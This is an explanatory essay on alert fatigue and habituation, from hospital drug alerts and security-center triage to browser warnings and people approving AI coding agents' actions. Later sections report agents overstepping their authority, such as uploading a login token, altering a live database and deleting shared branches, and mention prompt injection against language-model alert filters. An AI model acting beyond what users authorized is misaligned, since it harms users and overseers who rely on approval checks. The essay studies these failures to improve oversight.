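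People who distrust an AI may still put little effort into checking it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in the study was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with its predictions. This concentrates errors among the items that people see, which makes each check more worthwhile. But nobody then reviews the cases in which the AI is confident and wrong.

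## Alert fatigue in hospitals and security operations centers

Alarms are an older way to make errors more common among the cases that people see. An alarm monitors everything and alerts a person only when something looks wrong, which should make each check more worthwhile. But if it gives too many unimportant warnings, people may stop responding to the important ones.

### Why good alarms are mostly false

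The positive predictive value (PPV) of an alarm is the share of its warnings that are right. It depends on how common faults are as well as on how good the alarm is. If a share *p* of cases are faulty, and the alarm goes off in a share *s* of the faulty cases and a share *f* of the normal ones, then

PPV = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table applies this to an alarm that catches 99% of faults and misfires on 1% of normal cases.

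| Faults | Real alarms per million cases | False alarms per million cases | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

The alarm is equally good in every row. If engineers reduce faults from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, real alarms fall by 90% but false alarms stay almost the same, so alarms become less credible as the process becomes safer. *Why better operators receive worse warnings* makes a similar point about operators. Those who prevent more faults leave fewer for the alarm to catch, so a larger share of the warnings they receive is false.

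Raising the alarm's threshold makes it more credible but also makes it miss more faults. In the standard signal detection model, this alarm has a d′ of about 4.7, which is very high. Cutting its false alarms from 1% of normal cases to 0.01% would lower the share of faults it catches from 99% to about 82%. With faults at 1 in 10,000, its PPV would still be only 45%. Designers tend to prefer false alarms to misses because a missed fault can be a disaster, while a false alarm usually wastes only a little time. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low PPV because the danger is so rare, and that operators often respond to their alarms slowly or not at all.

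Ignoring an alarm can be reasonable. When all its warnings look alike, investigating them is worthwhile only if catching one fault justifies all the investigations needed to find it. That is about 11 investigations when 9% of warnings are correct (a positive predictive value, or PPV, of 9%) and about 100 when 1% are. The best policy is therefore to investigate either every warning or none, but people may investigate only some. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, mention probability matching, in which people respond to an alarm about as often as it tends to be right. Someone who investigated a random 9% of warnings from an alarm with a PPV of 9% would miss 91% of the faults it had flagged.

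### Drug alerts

When a doctor selects a drug in a hospital's ordering software, the software compares it with the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies. If it finds a known problem, it interrupts the order with an alert. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, an alert for a drug interaction describes the interaction and the harm it could cause. It often also recommends monitoring the patient, changing a dose or stopping a drug. The doctor can follow this advice or override the alert.

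Doctors override most of these alerts. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates between 49% and 96%, and more recent figures are mostly near the top of that range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. It cites rates of 91%, 94% and 96% from other recent studies, and 58%, 88% and 95% from early ones. The studies covered different hospitals and software, so they cannot show that the rate has risen, but there is no sign that it has fallen. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in 2026, also describes override rates above 90% and warns that overriding can become a habit.

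Alerts often interrupt staff during other tasks. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart "with a very specific goal" and being asked to update something else. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies that examined alerts. In some cases, staff had deliberately switched alarms off.

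### Too many alerts or the same alerts again

Clinicians might override alerts because they have too much to deal with or because they have seen the same alert too often. Ancker and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. The clinicians received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders, such as a notice that a patient was due for a vaccine. They accepted less than 1% of the drug alerts, so there was little room for acceptance to fall further. A typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders, so the reminders provide most of the useful evidence.

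| Difference between clinicians | Difference in acceptance of reminders | Ratio of acceptance rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower | 0.70 (0.60 to 0.82) |
| Repeats make up 5 percentage points more of the reminders | 10% lower | 0.90 (0.86 to 0.95) |
| 100 more visits a year | No significant difference | 1.01 (1.00 to 1.02) |
| Patients have one more type of illness on average | 51% lower, but not quite significant | 0.49 (0.23 to 1.03) |

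An alert counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. Repeats made up about 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug alerts. The estimates for repeated drug alerts were similar in size to those for reminders but were not statistically significant after adjustment.

Ancker and colleagues conclude that acceptance falls as the number of alerts and the share of repeats rise, but not as general workload rises. Their measure of workload was weak, however, because a part-time clinician with few visits a year may still be rushed at every one. A comparison between clinicians also can't show that repeats cause people to accept less. If a clinician dismisses a reminder about an overdue test, the software may show it again at the next visit, so clinicians who dismiss more reminders could receive more repeats as a result. Clinicians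 who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which contradicts a simple account of overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect this reflects some unmeasured difference between the clinicians' patients.

They also followed six new reminders after launch to test whether clinicians responded less to an alert as it became familiar. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, and patients who came late in the season may already have had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out a modest effect, and an earlier trial by Embi and Leonard did find one. Doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over the trial's 36 weeks.

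*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* gives more recent figures for alerts that appeared when a patient had a genetic variant that slows the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024, even though the yearly number rose from 232 to 612. A specific alert can apparently keep most of its effect for years, at least if each clinician rarely sees it.

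### Overrides that show good judgment

Clinicians can have a high override rate and still be paying attention. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 alerts call for a change to the prescription. A doctor who overrides exactly the other 900 has a 90% override rate and has judged every alert correctly. A doctor who overrides a random 900 has the same rate but acts on only about 10 of the 100 important alerts. Someone has to judge individual cases to tell the two doctors apart, and the same is true of approval rates for permission prompts.

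In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, pharmacists rated most alerts as correct in content but many as irrelevant to the patient. For example, the software may correctly identify two drugs that interact when the doctor is already monitoring the patient for that interaction. An allergy alert can be just as unhelpful if the patient has since taken the drug without a reaction. The positive predictive value of an interaction alert is therefore close to 100% if the event is two interacting drugs on the same chart, but it may be very low if the event is harm to the patient.

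The study of painkiller alerts suggests that clinicians override selectively. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients with a previous record of such painkillers, but the study's figures imply a rate of only about 4% for everyone else. Past use without problems is some reason to continue, though it doesn't guarantee safety. Override rates were also much lower in emergency care (4%) than in family and internal medicine (52%) or rheumatology (57%), where doctors may know more about a patient's history.

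The strength of an alert also matters. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a hospital's system intercepted 97% of the prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts, 54% of those that triggered warnings and 1% of those that triggered reminders. The overall rate of 33% is not close to the rate for any of the three levels. The rate for mandatory alerts may reflect how much choice prescribers had more than how carefully they read the alerts.

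Ancker and colleagues cite a chart review in which experts identified inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. This association is better evidence of alert fatigue than any override rate, because it links unimportant alerts to the dismissal of important ones.

A clinician's first response to an alert also influences later ones. In the New York study, clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 58% when they had accepted it the first time. Dismissing a repeat without reading it saves time and does no harm if the first override was right and nothing has changed, but if that override was wrong, clinicians almost never correct it when the alert repeats.

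### From detection rule to analyst

A security operations center (SOC) is a team that monitors an organization's computers and networks for attacks. Security tools check records of activity against detection rules, such as a rule that looks for a file resembling known malware, and produce an alert for each match. A security information and event management (SIEM) system combines alerts and records from many sources and raises an alarm when they fit a pattern the team has defined. A junior analyst usually looks at the alarm first and either closes it or passes it to a more experienced investigator.

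*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 115 million alerts that one security operations center recorded over four years, or about 79,000 a day. Only about 0.01% of the center's daily alerts were linked to true attacks, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), which works out to an average of about eight a day.

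An analyst may call an alarm false even when the tool has made no mistake. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the alarms were false positives "but we still have to look at them". When asked what they meant by a false positive, some participants distinguished false alarms, in which nothing relevant to security has happened, from "benign triggers", in which the rule correctly matches the activity it describes but the activity has a legitimate reason.

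One rule, for instance, detected vulnerable versions of Java. It was always right, but many companies knowingly ran old versions, so it produced many alarms that nobody would act on. In another SOC, analysts investigated a surge of unusual network traffic and found that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. A poorly written rule looked for text that attackers use to delete a database table, and it went off whenever one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. The SOC could not switch the rule off because it was also meant to catch real attacks.

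Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers. They base this on interviewees' recollections rather than a count of alarms, and the 99% figure was one person's estimate. In the survey, one participant said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. Benign triggers still matter for efforts to reduce alarms, because a more accurate detector will not remove them. The system also needs information about what is normal in that organization, much as drug software would need more information about the patient.

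The distinction may also help explain why researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a significant issue. But in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 14 of the 20 people agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. People who don't count benign triggers as false would report fewer false positives.

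Incentives add to the number of alarms people receive. Some SOCs monitor other companies' networks, and interviewees said analysts there tended to report anything suspicious because they feared fines or looking incompetent. This protects the analyst but leaves the customer with more harmless alarms to sort out. Some SOCs also judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick decisions.

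Few studies have measured how well analysts sort alarms. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 SOC employees alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each indicated a real security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. The sample was small, and people who know researchers are testing them may take more care than they would during a shift. Still, the result suggests that analysts find much of their skill hard to put into words, which makes their decisions difficult for others to check.

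### The alerts at Target

The 2013 theft of customer data from the US retailer Target is the best-known case of a true alert that nobody acted on. Attackers put malware on the company's payment terminals, then installed more malware to send the stolen data out of its network. Target's detection software, made by FireEye, raised alerts on November 30. The Associated Press (2014) reported in *Target acknowledges it didn't take immediate action on cyber breach alert* that the company's security team in Bangalore received these alerts and notified the team in Minneapolis. Target said its staff evaluated the activity and decided it "did not warrant immediate follow-up".

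The stolen data began to leave the network on December 2, according to *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report based on media accounts and expert analyses. A quick response to the first alerts might therefore have prevented most of the loss. Target's antivirus software had also detected suspicious behavior on the same server around November 28, and FireEye raised more alerts when the attackers updated their malware. Target learned of the theft only when the Department of Justice contacted it on December 12. The attackers took details of 40 million payment cards and personal information about up to 70 million customers.

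According to Target, someone looked at the alert and misjudged it. Alert fatigue is a plausible explanation, but nobody has shown that it was the cause. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff suggested that employees might have taken it for a false positive if the system went off often. A Target spokeswoman told the Associated Press that the company logged a "vast number of technical events" each week. Neither statement gives the number of similar alerts the team had received or how many were real, so it is unclear whether dismissing this one was careless.

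Other weaknesses also contributed to the attack. The attackers got in with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, whose free anti-malware program did not provide real-time protection. A former manager said that Target rarely required small contractors to use a second form of identification. Once inside, the attackers moved from a less sensitive part of the network to the payment system, which suggests that the company had not separated them properly. FireEye could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had not allowed it to. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most SOCs avoid such automatic responses because a false alarm could disrupt the business. Because the software was not trusted to act alone, a person had to decide, and that person may have distrusted it too.

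### How AI changes the analyst's job

Some AI systems can now do part of this sorting by filtering alerts or ranking them by risk. Newer ones that use language models can look up the background to an alert, summarize it and propose a verdict. The analyst then decides whether to agree.

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for handling alerts in security operations centers and found that only a few had evidence from real operations. Many of the others used public datasets of network traffic or system logs, which don't include analysts' judgments of each alert. They conclude that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work.

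Some field results are impressive. DeepCASE, which groups similar sequences of events so that analysts can judge a whole group at once, reduced analysts' workload by about 91% in an evaluation that included real company data. Another system caught 99.6% of highly critical alerts with a false-alarm rate of 0.001%. If 0.01% of alerts were attacks and the system caught them at the same rate, about 91% of its warnings would be right. But the second system's results come from a single organization, and outsiders cannot examine the data. Ndichu and colleagues also included some of their own work among the studies they rated.

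*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the most relevant trial of an AI that gives verdicts. It tested a Microsoft product that examines emails employees have reported as suspicious. The agent moves the most suspicious emails to the front of the queue and explains its verdict on each. Compared with a control group, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, gave verdicts that were 77% more accurate, and spent 53% more time on malicious emails.

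Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, so an independent trial would be more convincing. The number of malicious emails found per minute also partly reflects the order of the queue. An analyst who starts with the most suspicious emails will find more malicious ones per minute even without reading the agent's explanations. The improvement in accuracy is better evidence that the agent helped people make decisions.

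Bono also found that analysts did not automatically accept the agent's malicious verdicts, which is encouraging. Accepting a wrong benign verdict is more dangerous, though, because it lets the attack through, while accepting a wrong malicious verdict may keep a legitimate message from an employee. Analysts also have less reason to examine benign verdicts, especially if the agent has put those emails at the end of the queue.

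Other studies measured AI assistance rather than the checking of verdicts. In an earlier Microsoft trial that Ndichu and colleagues describe, 149 novices worked about 26% faster and 7% more accurately with an AI assistant, but the trial was unblinded and nobody has independently repeated it. A ten-month field study followed 45 analysts who had access to GPT-4. They asked it 3,090 questions, about seven per analyst per month, mostly to understand commands or to write text. Analysts who use AI this way still decide for themselves whether an alert is real.

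The task changes when AI gives the verdict. Suppose, for example, that a SOC receives 100,000 alerts a day, 10 of them from real attacks. An AI closes 90% of the harmless alerts and 2% of the real ones, which is about the highest miss rate that Ndichu and colleagues consider typical for working systems.

| | Alerts a day | From real attacks | Share from real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
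| Left for analysts | about 10,000 | 9.8 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Closed by the AI | about 90,000 | 0.2 | about 1 in 450,000 |

The analysts have far fewer alerts to sort, and each is ten times as likely to be real, though 99.9% are still harmless. But the AI wrongly closes a real alert about once every five days. To find it, someone would have to check about 450,000 closed alerts. If each check costs $0.50 and has a 60% chance of catching the error, as in the earlier calculation about incentives, checking is worthwhile only if catching a wrongly closed alert is worth at least $375,000. An attack often sets off several alerts, so wrongly closing one may not hide the attack completely. Even so, a person checking closed alerts would be looking for something much rarer than a person sorting the original alerts would, and each alert would come with a recommendation to ignore it.

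The AI's errors may also be hard to recognize. Filters often learn from analysts' past decisions, so an AI trained on the work of tired or overloaded analysts could learn to dismiss the same alerts they did. If it also writes the summary the analyst reads, it may leave out the detail that would have exposed the mistake. Because analysts can rarely explain their own decisions correctly, they may also struggle to tell whether the AI's explanation is sound.

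Attackers make the problem worse because, unlike drug interactions, they can adapt to the AI and design their activity to look harmless to it. If the AI is a language model, they may also be able to hide instructions for it in an email or a log entry, a technique called prompt injection. Ndichu and colleagues report that few studies of alert filters in real use test defenses against deliberate evasion. A low average error rate on past alerts may therefore be a poor guide to how the AI will perform against someone trying to fool it.

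## Habituation to security warnings and permission prompts

Habituation can make people stop hearing a clock tick simply because it keeps repeating. It doesn't require a decision, whereas doctors and security analysts who dismiss an alert have often decided, rightly or wrongly, that it isn't worth their time. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes habituation as the most basic form of learning, which biologists have found even in single-celled organisms. It helps an animal ignore things that have had no consequences, without the animal having to connect the stimulus with any particular outcome.

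In habituation, a person's response to a warning partly recovers after a break from the warning, and it returns when something sufficiently different appears. These two features help distinguish habituation from other reasons for ignoring a warning. Someone who had decided that the warning was worthless would probably still think so after the break, and a tired person would respond slowly to new things as well as familiar ones. Habituation also differs from habit, a learned action in response to a cue, such as pressing Enter whenever a box appears. Both habituation and habit may be at work when someone approves a prompt without reading it.

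### Repeated warnings in a brain scanner

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to track the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity as people looked at security warnings. Activity in visual areas fell sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that.

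In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), Vance, Kirwan and colleagues then tested whether a night's rest reverses the decline. They scanned 15 people at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Each day, participants saw 40 warnings mixed with ordinary software screens and rated how severe each one was. Each warning appeared four times, for three seconds at a time. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half varied in appearance.

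An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The average fell from 9.1 fixations per viewing on the first day to about 7.4 on the fifth. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, a fuller account of the study, reports that each repetition within a day reduced the count by about 0.25, for a total drop of 0.76 between the first viewing and the fourth. A night without warnings restored about 0.37, roughly half of the day's loss.

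The brain-scan evidence does not establish the conclusion of Vance, Kirwan and colleagues that people ignore warnings because of an automatic response in the brain rather than willful carelessness. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) showed 22 people 20 warnings and 20 ordinary screenshots six times each. Activity declined at similar rates for both in most of the affected regions, so the decline seems to happen with any repeated picture. It may partly mean that people need less effort to recognize familiar images. Participants also did not have to decide whether to heed a warning.

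Some evidence suggests that people can habituate to a warning they still take seriously. Several brain regions responded more strongly to warnings than to screenshots, but their response to both weakened at a similar rate. These regions included part of the insula, which other studies have linked to anticipating bad events. Participants in the five-day experiment rated warnings as more severe than ordinary software messages, even though they looked at the warnings less and less.

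### Three weeks of app warnings

The same researchers also measured how people respond to warnings on their own phones. They asked students to install and rank three Android apps every weekday for three weeks, using an online app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that asked for permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on this list, and were warned that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

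The analysis covered 102 students, of whom 55 saw a warning that always looked the same. This group refused 87% of the dangerous requests at the start and 55% after three weeks.

The decline was gradual. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning multiplied the odds of refusing a dangerous request by about 0.973. Students saw about 71 warnings in total, which together multiplied the odds by about 0.15. Odds of 8 to 1 in favor of refusing therefore fell to about 1.2 to 1, or a refusal rate of 54%.

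Several other causes of missed errors fit this result poorly. Students saw fewer than five warnings a day, so neither a long watch nor a tiring series of prompts can explain the decline. Rarity can't explain it either, because more than a third of the warnings (2,695 of 7,248) contained a dangerous request. In a final survey, students across the whole experiment rated their concern about dangerous permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for harmless ones.

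However, students could be concerned about a permission without believing that an app would abuse it. The researchers had checked that the apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning suffered no harm and may have learned that ignoring warnings was safe. They may also have tired of following the instructions. But the odds of refusal were about 2.2 times as high after a break of at least a day, and refusals declined more slowly in a second group whose warnings kept changing their appearance. Breaks and changes in appearance should make little difference to someone who had concluded that the store was safe. The effect of breaks was borderline, since it was significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction.

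People who have stopped reading a message may miss a change in what it says. Vance and colleagues describe an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its contents changed, only 14% noticed immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed by a factor of three.

### How ordinary notifications affect security warnings

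Habituation to one message can spread to others that look like it, an effect psychologists call generalization. Software companies encourage developers to make messages look consistent, and Android users in one large sample received an average of 26 notifications a day. People could therefore be habituated to a security warning before they first see it.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested this with 600 people online in *The Fog of Warnings*. Participants sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs, and had to click "continue" on a notification about their score after each picture. Some saw a security warning after the first picture, before any notification. Others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 notifications. Each group had about 60 people, and the warnings imitated Firefox messages. The table converts the odds from the researchers' analysis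 into percentages.

| Warning | Resemblance to the notification | Clicked through, no earlier notifications | Clicked through, after 14 notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site wants to know your location | Closest | 25% | 46% |
| A site wants to install a browser add-on | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program file | Slight | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros | Slight | 13% | 8% |

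Only the increase for the location request was clearly significant. The increase for the add-on was significant only in a one-tailed test, and the changes for the other two messages were not significant.

Tiredness does not seem to explain the increases. Two more groups saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and people who saw it late responded no faster than people who saw it early. But participants who saw a warning late had already clicked a button in a similar box 14 times, so they may have formed a habit of clicking there as well as paying less attention. The researchers acknowledge that learning where to click could have made people faster.

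*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers, reports two field experiments and an fMRI study that also found generalization. It argues that habituation can spread even when people can consciously tell a warning from a notification. If so, teaching developers to recognize dangerous commands may not be enough when an AI agent asks for approval of them in the same dialog box as dozens of harmless ones.

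### Android permissions

Before 2015, Android showed users a list of permissions when they installed an app, and they had to accept the whole list or give up the app. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied this system in *Android Permissions* (2012) with an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. In both, only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Just 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed.

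Habituation could explain why people who once read the permission list had stopped, but 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know that Android had permissions at all. It also can't explain the wrong answers in the survey, because respondents had the permissions in front of them. In signal detection terms, most users had low sensitivity. Making them look at the list would not have helped much unless they also understood it.

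Android 6.0, released in 2015, began asking for sensitive permissions while people were using an app. A request for the microphone makes more sense when someone has just pressed a record button, and refusing it no longer means giving up the app. But an app that needs several permissions may produce several prompts instead of one list at installation.

Bonné and colleagues followed 157 users of the new system for six weeks and reported in 2017 that they accepted 84% of requests. The refusals suggest that users did not approve everything automatically, but the overall rate cannot show whether they refused the right requests.

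### Twenty-five million browser warnings

Felt also worked with Devdatta Akhawe on one of the largest studies of how people respond to real warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to users who shared their usage data. Malware and phishing warnings appear when a site is on a list of known threats. An SSL warning appears when the browser cannot verify a site's identity, often because the site's owner made a mistake. The table shows how often users continued past each type of warning.

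| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7% | 23% |
| Phishing | 9% | 18% |
| SSL | 33% | 70% |

Firefox users stopped at more than nine out of ten malware and phishing warnings when no researchers were watching them or paying them to take part in an experiment. This contradicts the claim that people ignore all security warnings.

The difference between the browsers suggests that design matters, but the comparison was observational, and Firefox and Chrome users may have differed in other ways. Firefox could also remember a user's decision to trust a site despite an SSL error, while Chrome repeated the warning on later visits. Someone who regularly visited a harmless site with a faulty certificate could therefore add many more click-throughs to Chrome's total than to Firefox's. In a later experiment, Felt and colleagues showed some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's SSL warning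 and found that the design accounted for between a third and a half of the gap.

The SSL warnings also provide some evidence of habituation. According to Vance and colleagues, Akhawe and Felt found that users were most likely to ignore the most common SSL error and responded to it fastest. But an error that is common because many site owners make the same mistake may be less dangerous, so some users may have had good reason to dismiss it quickly.

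### When ignoring a warning is rational

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people are often right to reject security advice, because experts count the harm their advice could prevent but not the time users spend following it. He estimated that if users spent a minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing, that time would be worth about 100 times all losses from phishing. He also claimed that nearly every certificate warning was a false alarm.

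We can test his argument with the earlier formula for the reward that makes checking worthwhile. Reading a warning is worthwhile if *pDL* ≥ *c*, where *p* is now the share of warnings that mark a real danger, *D* is how much reading raises the chance of avoiding it, *L* is the user's loss if the danger is real, and *c* is the value of the time spent reading. Suppose reading takes 10 seconds, which is worth about 8 cents at $30 an hour, and *D* is 0.6.

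| Warnings that mark a real danger | Smallest loss that makes reading worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1.39 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $139 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $13,900 |

Phishing warnings, which rely on lists of known threats, probably belong near the top of the table, and SSL warnings much further down. Herley's argument therefore fits one pattern in the browser data well: people heed malware and phishing warnings much more often than SSL warnings.

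It fits the app experiment less well. If students had believed that every dangerous permission would lead to harm, reading the warnings would have been worthwhile for any loss above about 37 cents. Most people would pay much more than that to keep their photos. Ignoring the warnings makes sense only if students thought abuse was very unlikely. If they expected 1 in 1,000 of the dangerous apps to do harm, for example, the loss would have to exceed about $370 to make reading worthwhile. Some students may have come to think abuse was that rare after installing several such apps without trouble, but that belief would not explain why changing a warning's appearance made a difference.

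Herley's comparison also understates the benefit of everyone's caution, because it counts only the phishing losses that remain after people have taken some care and browsers have blocked some attacks. If everyone stopped taking precautions, losses would rise, perhaps by a lot, since attackers would have more reason to try. Current losses may still be a reasonable guide to what one person gains from a little more caution.

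The calculation also includes only the user's own losses. Ignoring a warning at work, like skipping a check, can be rational for an employee and still cause large losses for the employer and its customers.

### Consent banners and login requests

A field experiment on consent requests offers some evidence that habituation to one kind of message spreads to similar ones. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed versions of a consent dialog to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users accepted more often when the dialog looked more like a software license agreement. They suggested that years of clicking through such agreements had trained people to accept anything similar. Böhme and Köpsell did not measure or vary how many agreements each user had seen, so this remains an inference.

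Habituation to cookie banners is hard to separate from convenience. In a field study with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, Utz and colleagues (2019) found that the banner's position, the choices it offered and the prominence of each choice all affected what people did. A visitor who clicks a bright "accept" button may have stopped noticing what banners say, or may know what the button does and want to read the page.

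Requests to approve a login create a more serious risk. Some companies send a prompt to an employee's phone whenever someone enters the employee's password, so an attacker who has stolen the password can trigger the prompt repeatedly. Uber reported in 2022 that an attacker had done this to one of its contractors, who ignored several requests but eventually approved one and let the attacker in. The contractor may have wanted to stop the interruptions or thought the request was genuine, so the case doesn't show that repetition reduced their attention.

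Repeated requests can succeed even if attention never declines. Microsoft reported in 2022 that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If every request independently had a 1% chance of approval, an attacker who sent 50 would have a 39% chance of getting at least one approved.

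## How people approve the actions and code of AI agents

AI agents ask for approval repeatedly, much like an attacker who sends a user repeated login prompts, but most of the agents' requests are genuine and harmless. Refusing one also delays work that the user asked for.

### When an agent asks for permission

Agents differ in which actions need permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compares six coding agents. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask before they change a project's files with their built-in editing tools, while Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor don't. All six can also run shell commands, which can start almost any program on the computer. Five of the six have rules for which commands need permission, and Claude Code has about 150 of them. Codex CLI and Cursor normally run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files a command can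 reach. If a command fails there, they ask for permission to run it again outside the sandbox. An approval rate therefore depends on the agent's rules as well as its users' habits.

Prompts can be hard to read even when the action is trivial. In one example from the same paper, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file just outside the project folder. The prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, edited it with a program called `sed`, and searched for the result. One option was to approve the command and not be asked about `sed -i` again. Since `sed -i` can edit any file the user can edit, someone who chose this option to fix one word could be approving many later edits without seeing them.

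According to Anthropic, Claude Code users who tire of prompts can use a sandbox, but they have to configure it for each new capability. They can also turn off every prompt with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` setting, or use auto mode, in which an automated check approves or blocks actions for them.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic introduced auto mode partly because users were accepting 93% of manual approval prompts. Like doctors' override rates, this figure alone doesn't show that people review carelessly, since a perfect reviewer would approve 95% of requests if 5% deserved refusal.

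Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 prompts, 50 of which deserve refusal, and both approve 93%. One reads every prompt and is slightly too cautious, while the other refuses 7% at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests refused | 50 of 50 | about 3 or 4 of 50 |
| Harmless requests refused | 20 of 950 | about 66 or 67 of 950 |
| Approval rate for all requests | 93% | 93% |
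| Approval rate for bad requests | 0% | 93% |

The last row is the one that matters, and it cannot be worked out from the overall rate. Users also refuse some actions for reasons unrelated to danger, such as changing their mind or wanting the agent to try another approach.

The 97% approval rate that Anthropic later reported does not show that users had become more careless. By then, some users had moved to auto mode and no longer answered manual prompts, so this figure and the earlier one probably cover different people and different requests. The agent may also have improved.

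It is unclear how many requests deserve refusal. To test auto mode, Anthropic collected 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Anthropic says the set is small because it can record such an action only after an agent attempts something dangerous in a real session. In incidents from its internal log, one agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster and another tried to alter the structure of a live database.

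These actions can look like sensible steps towards the user's goal. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project's code). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A reviewer could fully understand the deletion command and still approve it without noticing that it went beyond the request.

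### An experiment on actions that go too far

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how often people approve AI agents' actions. In an August 2026 study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 scripted actions in a day of email and travel planning. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, went beyond those tasks.

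The first group approved or refused each action. In the second, a language model let eight actions through and asked participants about the other ten, including all seven overreaching actions. The third group first set rules for whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act in each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information). Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

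| | Asked about every action | Model reviewed first | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that were for overreaching actions | 39% | 70% | 52% |
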